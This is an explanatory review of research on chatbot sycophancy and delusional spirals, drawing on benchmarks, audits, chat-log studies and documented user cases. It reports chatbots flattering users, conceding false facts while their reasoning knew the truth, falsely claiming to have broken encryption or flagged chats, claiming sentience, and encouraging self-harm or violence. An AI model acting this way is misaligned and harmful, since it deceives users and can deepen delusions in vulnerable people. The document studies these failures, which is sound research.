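| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The totals for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the replies, which could have affected its own score.

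These figures are strong evidence against relying on short tests, but they don't show that models become easier to persuade as a conversation goes on. Each conversation ends at its first collapse, so the total number of collapsed conversations can only rise. A model with a constant 5% chance of collapsing on each turn would do so in 23% of conversations within five turns and 72% within 25.

A better measure is how often a model gives in among the conversations where it hasn't already done so. On false facts, Claude Sonnet 5 gave in during turns 6 to 10 in 34% of the conversations where it had held out until then. For turns 16 to 20, the figure was 7%. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it fell from 27% to 11%. The questions on which models give in most easily probably drop out first, which could hide some increase on the others, but there is no sign that models generally become more likely to give in as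 a conversation continues. Gemini is the exception early on, giving in during turns 6 to 10 in 86% of its remaining conversations. Tang and colleagues also found that a weakening position didn't reliably predict that a model would give in later, and that the more resistant models often recovered after a partial concession.

The way the user argues affects how often the model gives in. DeepSeek collapsed on 50% of the false facts within five turns when the simulated user adapted to its replies, compared with 20% when the user followed fixed scripts. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% to 26% for other tactics. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics, so this difference may partly reflect when it used emotional appeals.

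In many collapses, the model's written reasoning still contained the correct fact. The share ranged from 50% for Claude Sonnet 5 on false facts to 89% for a small Olmo model on stereotypes. In one conversation, DeepSeek agreed after 12 turns that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Its reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply contained no correction. A user who reads only the reply would think the model had changed its mind and count that as evidence for the claim.

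### Gentler conversations

Few people argue with a chatbot for 25 turns. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used shorter conversations in which a simulated user shares a personal problem, asks for help and pushes back more naturally. Eight recent models gave five replies in each of 390 scenarios. The share of scenarios in which a model failed the sycophancy test ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers had drafted two versions of each scenario and favoured the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, failed. The rates therefore probably overstate how often the models are sycophantic in ordinary use, especially DeepSeek.

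Of the failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply. If failures were spread evenly across the five replies, 80% would come after the first. The higher figure suggests some build-up, although the user's pressure was also designed to increase.

A model is sometimes right to change its position. Pulipaka and colleagues applied the SYCON Bench scoring to 55 conversations in which the user supplied good new evidence, and it counted a flip in 25 of them. This doesn't overturn SYCON Bench's results, because its own users offer no such evidence, but the same scoring would penalise a model for changing its position in response to good evidence in an ordinary conversation.

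Instructions can also reduce the build-up. Telling the model to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 27% to 3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64% to 7%. But the same instruction raised Gemini's failure rate from 5.5% to 42% in separate scenarios that tested whether the model responded properly to the user's feelings. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth lowered Gemini's sycophancy rate to 25% without making it colder, although the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules.

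Some models agree with the user at once, so their agreement can't increase much over the conversation. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tracked models' positions over five turns with users who held a definite view. In 44% of these conversations, the model didn't share the user's view at first but did by the end. This shift was more common when users asked for the model's opinion directly (51%) than when they argued their case indirectly (36%). But the indirect approach produced more sycophancy overall, because models often conceded in their first reply.

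### Long context, memory and user profiles

As a conversation gets longer, the model's input contains more text, more information about the user and more of the model's earlier agreement. Several studies try to separate the effects of these three changes.

Length alone seems to matter little in large models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed 32,000 tokens of neutral, analytical conversation before their test questions, and inappropriate agreement fell by 1.45 percentage points on average, though they tested only that length. Conversations that revealed a user's personality and views had more effect, raising agreement in 13 of 14 models by up to 10.5 points. The user profiles mentioned in the last section raised it in all 14, by 0.3 to 21 points.

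For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected real conversations from 38 students, who took their everyday questions to a chatbot for two weeks. Their histories averaged about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then gave five models ten personal disputes in which Reddit readers had blamed the person asking. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong. The table shows the sycophancy rate without any history, and the change in percentage points when the model received a student's conversations or a memory profile made from them.

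| Model | No history | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The memory profile was much shorter than the conversations but usually had a larger effect. It came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may partly explain why. How well a model understood the student's personality made no significant difference to how often it agreed. Even unrelated conversations raised the agreement rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the effect did not depend on the user.

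In political explanations, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini moved towards a student's views only when the conversation history let them infer those views accurately. They then moved by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

Memory can also carry agreement into a new conversation in which the user applies no pressure. *PersistBench* (2026) pairs objective questions with stored memories that contain strong opinions or claims of expertise, and tests whether the answer shifts towards them. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) examined three popular memory systems and also found that they may increase sycophancy. A turn limit or a fresh chat can break a repetition loop, but it therefore protects less against sycophancy if the new conversation includes a stored profile of the user.

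The evidence closest to a spiral concerns the content of earlier replies. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes 80,433 trials by Prasad on six models. Longer conversations reliably affected sycophancy only in models with fewer than about 20 to 24 billion active parameters. Whether the earlier conversation leaned towards agreement or correction mattered much more than its length. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), the length of a run of emotionally validating replies had a correlation of about −0.33 with the safety of later replies. That correlation could partly reflect which models and conversations produced the long runs, whereas Prasad deliberately varied the earlier text.

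These studies hold either the user or the earlier conversation fixed, so none shows how users and chatbots influence each other as a conversation develops. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted statistical models to real chat logs. The models explained the logs significantly better when they included the chatbot's influence on the user as well as the user's influence on the chatbot.

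## What real conversations and audits show about delusional spirals

Most experiments so far have used simulated users or tasks lasting a few minutes, while a real spiral can last for weeks. Much of what is known about real spirals comes from chat logs that people shared after being harmed.

### Two documented cases

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, gave the *New York Times* his entire ChatGPT history. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of the newspaper's August 2025 report, he spent 300 hours over 21 days that May talking to the chatbot. ChatGPT wrote more than a million words in response to his 90,000.

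The conversation began with a question about pi and moved on to physics. Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, said the replies turned from fairly accurate to flattering at this point. ChatGPT then called a vague idea about numbers and time revolutionary. At midnight, eight hours after the first question, Brooks, who hadn't finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world.

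When Brooks wanted proof, ChatGPT wrote real programs that tried to use the theory to break standard encryption. It made little headway, then falsely claimed to have succeeded. Brooks now believed that the world's computer security was in danger, so he sent warnings drafted by ChatGPT to security professionals and government agencies. Only one person replied, and they asked for proof. The others' silence was good evidence against the theory, but ChatGPT told Brooks that they were silent because his findings were so serious.

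Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times and got reassurance every time. The chat model based each answer on much the same story, so fifty answers provided little more evidence than one. The simulated user in the Bayesian model makes the same mistake by treating every reply as independent evidence.

Eventually he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which he used at work, and it put the chance that the theory was true close to zero. The reporters later gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the original conversation and asked for the next reply. Both models encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. The test was small, but it suggests that Gemini helped more because it hadn't seen the earlier conversation than because it was a more sceptical model.

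Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also analysed the transcript. According to Nolan (2025) in *Fortune*'s Chinese edition, Adler found that ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI.

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he asked it about the theory that the world is a computer simulation, according to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), a *New York Times* reprint. eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* reports that ChatGPT told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within.

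Torres spent the next week convinced that he was trapped in a false universe. In the newspaper's account, quoted by the blogger John Gruber (2025), ChatGPT advised him to change his medication and have "minimal interaction" with people, and he did both. The delusion lifted after he asked ChatGPT further questions, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*.

Chandra and colleagues point out that both men came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them, and that both kept spiralling anyway.

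### The chat logs of 19 people

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some had answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. Among the chats where the researchers could identify the model, 81% involved GPT-4o and 11.8% involved GPT-5.

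The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes, which are definitions of things a message might do, such as claiming that the chatbot is sentient. They then had Gemini 3 Flash score each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted each code, given the three messages before it. Most codes needed a score of 7 to count as a match, and the most sensitive needed a 9. The table shows some of the results.

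| What the message does | Share |
|---|---|
| Chatbot shows any of six signs of sycophancy | over 80% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims that other people admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
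| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

Moore and colleagues describe a common pattern that combines several of these. The chatbot rephrases what the user said, extends it, and then tells the user that the idea is unique and important. In one log, a user wondered whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient. The chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy."

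About half of the logs involved an invented scientific theory, and about half discussed AI sentience. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person at some point and expressed friendship or romantic interest. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience.

The first figure in the table, over 80%, should be interpreted with the most caution. A chart that averages across participants puts it lower, at over 70%. One of the six signs is restating the user's message, which a good listener also does. The researchers checked Gemini's coding by hand, and the results suggest that Gemini flagged too many messages.

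To check Gemini's coding, several of the researchers coded 560 messages themselves. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.61 among the researchers and 0.57 between Gemini and their majority verdict. Half of the messages were a random sample, and Gemini found a match in 49 of these 280, while the majority of researchers found one in 25. Gemini wrongly matched about 12% of the messages in which the researchers had found no match. If it made independent errors at that rate on each of the six signs of sycophancy, it would find at least one sign in about half of all messages that had none. Error rates vary by code, so this estimate can't be used to correct the 80% figure, but the true share could be much lower.

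Gemini and the researchers barely agreed on when to apply the code for a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities (kappa = 0.08), so results that depend on that code are unreliable.

### What long conversations have in common

Moore and colleagues also tested which messages go with long conversations. For every message, they predicted how much of the conversation was still to come from whether a code applied and how far through the conversation the message was. In simplified form,

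log(messages remaining) = a + b × code + c × position,

where the code is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. If b is 0.69, messages with the code have twice as many messages after them as other messages at the same relative position. Romantic interest, from either side, had a larger effect than that. Claims of sentience by the chatbot also went with longer conversations, as did claims of grand significance.

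The result shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, but the method can't show that romance keeps people talking. At a given relative position, the number of messages remaining depends only on the conversation's total length. A message at the halfway point has 500 after it in a conversation of 1,000 messages, and 50 in a conversation of 100. Romantic messages would also be more common in long conversations if people grew attached only after talking for a long time. Moore and colleagues say that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it.

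The logs also contain 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, each confirmed by two researchers. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. One of the 19 participants died by suicide. Another 82 messages expressed violent thoughts about other people. The chatbot discouraged violence after 16.7% of these and encouraged it after 33.3%. (One passage in the study gives 17% for encouragement, but the introduction and a chart both give a third.)

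All of these people had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often chatbots cause harm. It also has no comparison group. GPT-4o may have flattered contented users just as often, in which case flattery alone wouldn't explain why these 19 were harmed. A few people also account for much of the data, with one participant contributing 31% of all the messages.

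### Testing ChatGPT on its own website

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an audit done at Princeton, compared models directly by giving each the same kind of user. Kimi K2, an open model, played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The conversations opened with 14 different prompts about conspiracies, mania or psychosis, and home-made science.

Each prompt went to GPT-4o and GPT-5, both on the ChatGPT website and through the API, the connection software developers use. Nearly all automated tests use the API because it is cheap and quick. For the website, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

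Two assistants graded each reply for four good behaviors, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They rated each instance's strength from 1 to 3, and the score for each behavior is the sum of its ratings divided by the number of turns. In a 20-turn conversation, a chatbot that flattered mildly in ten turns and strongly in two would score (10 × 1 + 2 × 3) / 20 = 0.8 for sycophancy.

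On the website, GPT-4o's score for bad behavior was three times that of GPT-5. In a conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, then a fake official denial to go with it. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn and flattered users more often than it pushed back.

The two models suggested outside help about equally often on the website, but at different times. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on, when a user in trouble is likely to need it more. Even good advice could be detached from reality. One simulated user kept chatting while claiming to call a crisis line, then to be in an ambulance, then to have reached the hospital, and GPT-5 responded encouragingly each time.

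The API was a poor substitute for the website. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API, and on the website it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less and behaved somewhat better through the API. OpenAI offered these API versions so that developers could test the models used on the website. Hidden instructions and filters on the website may explain the differences, but outsiders can't check this.

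Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results with an earlier test that used the same prompts on the same GPT-5 API version. In August, the model had shown about ten times as much bad behavior as good. By early October, the ratio had roughly reversed.

They rightly treat this as a warning about silent updates, but the change probably has a specific cause. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company had retrained GPT-5 to handle delusions and distress better, and labeled one of the improved versions "gpt-5-oct-3". If the API version received the same training, the reversal is independent evidence that the retraining worked.

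Each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, and the two graders agreed moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviors in a turn. The conversations were far shorter than Brooks's, which had more than 5,000 exchanges. The assistants used temporary chats, so memory played no part.

### Spiral-Bench and a newer test

The August results came from Spiral-Bench, a test by the independent researcher Sam Paech, who also worked on the Princeton audit and the study of chat logs. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes the test's 30 simulated conversations, each 20 turns long. Kimi K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced "seeker" who may chase a conspiracy theory or develop a wild idea. GPT-5 then grades every reply on nine behaviors, including claims of consciousness.

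In August 2025, GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, scored over 86 out of 100, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4, The Decoder reported. These scores are more than a year old and cover none of today's leading models. GPT-5's high score also seems to conflict with the poor August results in the audit. The score and the audit results probably come from different versions of GPT-5, since the audit covered only the chat version.

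A model's score also depends on which simulated users it talks to. *AI induced psychosis* (2025) used a different set and found that Claude Sonnet 4, which had done poorly on Spiral-Bench, handled them quite well.

*DelusionEval* (August 2026) uses real conversations in which people were harmed, rather than invented users. It gives a model part of a conversation and grades how the model continues it. Newer and larger models were not consistently better. All else equal, models behaved considerably worse when they received more of the earlier conversation. GPT-5.4, for example, showed more delusional behavior and was less likely to discourage violence.

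This seems to conflict with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. But their text was neutral, while *DelusionEval*'s comes from actual spirals. *DelusionEval* is limited because its conversations come from only 18 people and the model can't affect what the user writes next. Still, its results are a reason to doubt that the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 began a steady trend.

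### How common are these conversations?

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users and 0.01% of messages in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu notes in *About chatbot psychosis* that the company's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million. At that number, 0.07% would be about 560,000 people a week.

The number is a count of people who may be having a mental health emergency while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause, and many of them would have been ill without it. It may not include people like Brooks, whose therapist didn't consider him psychotic.

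OpenAI acknowledges that these signs are also hard to detect. Suppose that 2 users in 10,000 show them, and a detector finds both but wrongly flags 5 others. It would report a rate of 0.07% instead of 0.02%, and most of the people it flagged would be well. A detector that missed many cases would underestimate the rate.

Anthropic researchers looked for a broader kind of harm in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. One category, reality distortion potential, covers conversations that could lead a user to a false picture of the world. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential of this kind. In some of these severe cases, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" to endorse elaborate stories of persecution or a grand spiritual identity.

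This figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's because it counts conversations, while OpenAI's counts weekly users. A person who has 50 conversations a week has 50 chances for one of them to go wrong. The researchers call the cases "potential" because they usually couldn't see what the user went on to believe or do. They did find some cases in which users adopted and acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had supported.

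Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm grew between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues don't know why. Claude may have changed, or different people may have started sending feedback. These potentially harmful conversations also got more thumbs-up than average, so training on the ratings would reward them, much as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o rewarded flattery.

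Counts of known cases are far smaller. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, and say that reports have linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Such counts include only cases that somebody recognised and reported.

### Illness, the user and the model

Neither Brooks nor Torres had a known history of psychosis, but that doesn't settle whether ChatGPT caused what happened to them. Gruber argues that ChatGPT fed delusions that were already there, and is right that the newspaper's report can't prove causation. Torres was taking medication for sleep and anxiety, and he raised the simulation theory himself. But plenty of people take such medication or wonder about simulations without losing touch with reality, so neither fact shows that he was already deluded.

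Professionals disagreed about what was wrong with Brooks. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without trouble. His therapist, who had met him, but only after the episode, found him neither psychotic nor clinically delusional. Vasan called the chatbot an accelerant that turned a small spark into a fire, which is consistent with both an existing vulnerability and the chatbot contributing to the episode.

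Brooks's friend Louis and other friends also came to believe in the discovery, from screenshots and messages that Brooks sent them. They are unlikely to have all had the same hidden illness. Polished text that flatters somebody's ideas can apparently persuade people who only read it second-hand.

Users shape these conversations. One person in the logs asked the chatbot to disregard reality. Another obtained a passage describing the chatbot's mystical personality and repeatedly pasted it into new conversations. But some of the false ideas started with the model. One user came to believe there was a way to see the future after the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. When another user cited articles and friends' opinions as evidence against a belief, the chatbot explained them away.

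A user can also be interested in a subject without asking to be deceived about it. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes a 53-year-old Californian who already believed in past lives. ChatGPT told her she was 42,000 years old. She says that she never asked for role play, and that the claims came to seem true because the chatbot kept insisting on them. A model trained to match its users' interests could easily make such claims even if nobody intended it to.

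The Princeton audit is the closest thing to an experiment on how the model contributes to delusional spirals. The simulated users had the same openings and instructions, yet bad behavior differed threefold between two models. The model's training therefore strongly affects what a vulnerable user reads. How much that changes the user's health is unknown, because the audit's users were simulated by Kimi K2 and no study has yet followed similar people with and without chatbots for long enough to measure the effect. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with outside researchers, which would be a first step toward finding out.

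### Which safeguards work?

OpenAI's main response was to retrain the model. Its October 2025 announcement gives three results for conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems.

| Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimate for real use | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 65% fewer undesired replies |
| Ratings by clinicians (n = 677) | GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired replies |
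| Automated test on over 1,000 hard conversations | Previous GPT-5 | Acceptable replies up from 27% to 92% |

The automated test showed the largest improvement, with failures falling from 73% to 8%. The clinicians' result showed a smaller improvement but is probably more trustworthy. Even so, clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, and OpenAI wrote the definition of a good reply that all three tests use. The Princeton results also suggest improvement, but nobody has measured whether fewer users end up deluded.

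OpenAI also began to send sensitive conversations to a safer model, but that model normally receives the earlier transcript. When reporters gave Brooks's conversation to Gemini and Claude, both carried on in the same way. Routing can therefore help only if the second model does not continue the transcript's pattern of agreement, and *DelusionEval* suggests that long transcripts make this harder. Kirgis and colleagues add that outsiders have no practical way to test the router on a large scale.

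In August 2025 ChatGPT began to remind people to take breaks during long sessions. OpenAI does not report the effect of these reminders separately. A break might help someone who is losing sleep, as Brooks was, but they can return to the same conversation afterward.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company tries to cut off conversations that are heading down a rabbit hole or suggest another way of thinking. Vasan saw no sign of this in the pages she read. ChatGPT recognised Brooks's distress only after he had broken free and told it how badly the experience had affected him.

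Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behavior at Anthropic, said that a chatbot deep in a long conversation can have trouble noticing that it has wandered into absurdity. The company was trying to get Claude to examine users' theories critically and express concern about grandiose ideas or changes of mood, and had introduced a new system to do this. The newspaper reported no results for this system.

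Ending a chat addresses the problem more directly because it removes the transcript. Brooks's experience with Gemini is the best evidence for this, though it is a single case. But material from earlier chats can carry over into a new one. Toner thinks ChatGPT's memory feature may have made spirals worse, and people in the chat logs devised rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot from one session to the next. They also feared that the company would erase it, and a forced ending could seem to confirm that fear.

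Crisis hotline numbers also have limits. Many of the people in the logs went through repeated crises, so Moore and colleagues suggest that trained responders could join the chat directly. They also recommend that general-purpose chatbots stop claiming sentience or expressing love and friendship for users. Testing this change would be simple and would show whether such messages prolong conversations.

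### Lawsuits and regulators

In November 2025 two American legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, with allegations that include dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the parents in an earlier case over the death of a 16-year-old argue in their filings that OpenAI's own report on GPT-5 shows inadequate testing for the behaviors that lead to such tragedies.

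These are allegations. The research leaves open whether the chatbot caused the harm, and a court would have to decide that. The transcripts will be very important because they record exactly what the chatbot told each user and when.

*Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission had received seven complaints alleging that chatbots had caused or amplified delusions and paranoia. In one, a mother said ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

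## How these patterns differ from stable character traits

The chatbot that flattered Allan Brooks for three weeks may have had a stable tendency to flatter, or it may have developed one during the conversation. Which is true affects what a developer should fix. Psychologists have debated a similar question about people for decades.

### Traits and situations

In 1937, Gordon Allport described a personality trait as a stable tendency that takes different forms in different situations. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, give agreeableness as an example. An agreeable person may reassure someone in one situation and accept a compromise in another. Allport called such acts functionally equivalent because they express the same tendency, even though they look different.

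Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) challenged the idea that traits predict what people do. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the claim that the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behavior rarely exceeds about 0.20, a level at which the trait accounts for 4% of the variation in the behavior. Situationists, who share Mischel's doubts, point to experiments in which trivial circumstances changed how people acted. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) mentions one in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and another in which lawnmower noise made them less helpful.

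Some critics of situationism dispute the experiments, while others accept that situations matter and include them in their idea of a trait. David Funder, for instance, argued in 2006 that persons, situations and behaviors each make sense only in relation to the other two. Two people may talk equally often on average, but one talks at parties and the other at work, and both patterns can be stable.

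A weak correlation with one act is also compatible with a strong correlation with the average of many. If each act has a correlation of r with the trait, and the acts have nothing else in common, the average of n acts has a correlation of

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r²).

If a trait has a correlation of 0.2 with a single act, it has a correlation of 0.71 with the average of 25 acts. A chatbot writes millions of replies, so a tendency that barely predicts any single reply can still be a marked trait of the model.

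### Five tests for a chat model

For a chat model, the idea of a trait as a consistent disposition leads to five tests:

1. Does the pattern recur in separate conversations?
2. Does it survive a change of topic?
3. Does it depend on how long the conversation has run?
4. Does it vanish after a fresh start?
5. Does it persist across model versions?

The first and fourth tests sound alike but can give different results. A pattern that takes twenty turns to develop will disappear when a new conversation starts, but it may return in every conversation that lasts that long. The last test has no real equivalent in people. It helps show whether a pattern is specific to one set of weights or comes from the way a company trains its models. A pattern that the next version lacks could still have been a trait of the old one.

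The table applies the tests to four patterns, using results from earlier sections.

| Pattern | Separate conversations | New topic | Longer conversation | Fresh start | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed joke | Recurs | Disappears | Not needed | Survives | May change |
| Lean towards agreement | Recurs | Survives, with varying strength | Mixed evidence | Survives | Strength changes |
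| Sycophancy spiral | Recurs with some users | Little tested | Needed | Probably weakens | Risk changes |
| Attractor state | Recurs if they run long enough | Mostly survives | Needed | Vanishes, then can return | Often changes |

A model that always tells the same coffee joke has a narrow habit, because it tells the joke only when someone asks for one. The lack of variety behind it is broader. In Parikh's census of one-word answers, more than a quarter of the categories, from trees to tools, each had one dominant answer. The goblin habit falls between the two in breadth, since it spread across prompts and versions but remained a single verbal tic.

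Of these patterns, the tendency to agree most resembles a stable trait. It can appear in the first reply, and it takes several forms that look functionally equivalent, such as dropping a right answer, echoing a political opinion or taking the user's side in a quarrel. Among the three open models that Yang and colleagues compared, the finished OLMo 3 scored highest or tied for highest on tests of all three behaviors. But three models is a very small sample, and the tendency's strength can vary greatly with the situation. GPT-4o rarely gave way in Hong and colleagues' debates but soon gave in to users who defended a stereotype.

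Kocielnik and colleagues have the strongest evidence against calling sycophancy a trait. They ran 11 models through four tasks under dozens of combinations of settings, once with a questionnaire earlier in the conversation and once without. They checked whether the settings that raised a behavior in one run also raised it in the other. The average correlation was 0.98 for implicit bias but −0.02 for sycophancy. For one large Qwen model, the sycophancy correlation was −0.96, so the settings that made it conform more in one run made it conform less in the other.

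Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the sycophancy came from the context, not from a disposition, but this goes too far because their correlation compares a model only with itself. Suppose one model agrees with users 70% to 72% of the time in every setting, and another does so 20% to 22% of the time. If the small differences between settings are random, both models will have a correlation near zero, even though the first is far more sycophantic. The result does show that a few lines of earlier text can change how much a model agrees.

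An attractor state fits the idea of a trait less well because it takes time to appear. When Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate each other, all the models started in roughly the same region of the embedding space and moved apart over the turns. A test of first replies would therefore have missed much of what distinguished them at the end. But Ko and Geiping also found that the end regions held across 20 topics, as one would expect of a trait.

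### What models say about themselves

The easiest way to look for traits is to give the model a personality questionnaire. Models answer these quite consistently, but their answers are weak evidence of how they behave.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave questionnaires to six base models and their post-trained versions. Post-training made the self-descriptions more stable. They then compared the self-descriptions of 12 post-trained models with their behavior in tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% pointed in the direction expected from research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

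A prompt to act agreeable made the models describe themselves as much more agreeable, but it had no detectable effect on their sycophancy. This may not hold for every persona. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study by Shah and colleagues that found correlations of up to 0.87 between a persona's agreeableness and its sycophancy.

Broad traits predict specific acts poorly in people too, so Kocielnik and colleagues also asked models about the exact behavior they were going to test. When the questions and the test were in the same conversation, a model's stated intentions correlated at 0.47 with its sycophancy. In separate conversations, the correlation fell to −0.07. The model seems to have followed its own answers while they were in the transcript.

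Questionnaires written for people may also measure the wrong things. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things chat models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. 151 people then rated samples of the models' replies. The average correlation between self-description and human rating was only 0.09. It was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but with so few models even that could be chance. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded.

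The human ratings agreed reasonably well with those of three AI judges (average correlation 0.51), so observers could see differences between the models that the models' self-descriptions didn't reveal. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that self-reports predicted behavior poorly across 25 models and four traits, even when the scenarios closely matched the questions. A developer who wants to know whether a model is sycophantic has to test its replies.

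### Persona vectors

Researchers can also look for traits in a model's internal activity. In 2025, Chen and colleagues, in work with Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, which are directions in that activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method. One set of prompts elicits the trait and an opposing set suppresses it. A judge model keeps the replies that clearly do what the prompts intended, and the vector is the difference between the two averages:

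v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it.

Adding a multiple of the vector v while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Developers can also use the vectors to monitor changes during fine-tuning and to filter training data.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from 17 copies of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model, saved at different points in pretraining. They found usable vectors, including one for sycophancy, within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early copies still changed the behavior of the finished chat model. Post-training therefore didn't have to create the sycophancy direction from scratch.

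Finding a sycophancy direction in a model doesn't show how sycophantic the model is by default. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that adding the sycophancy vector had less effect after DPO, and they conclude that this stage suppresses the trait. In Yang and colleagues' tests, however, OLMo 3 became slightly more sycophantic during DPO. The first result measures how far adding the vector can move the model, while the second measures how the model behaves without it.

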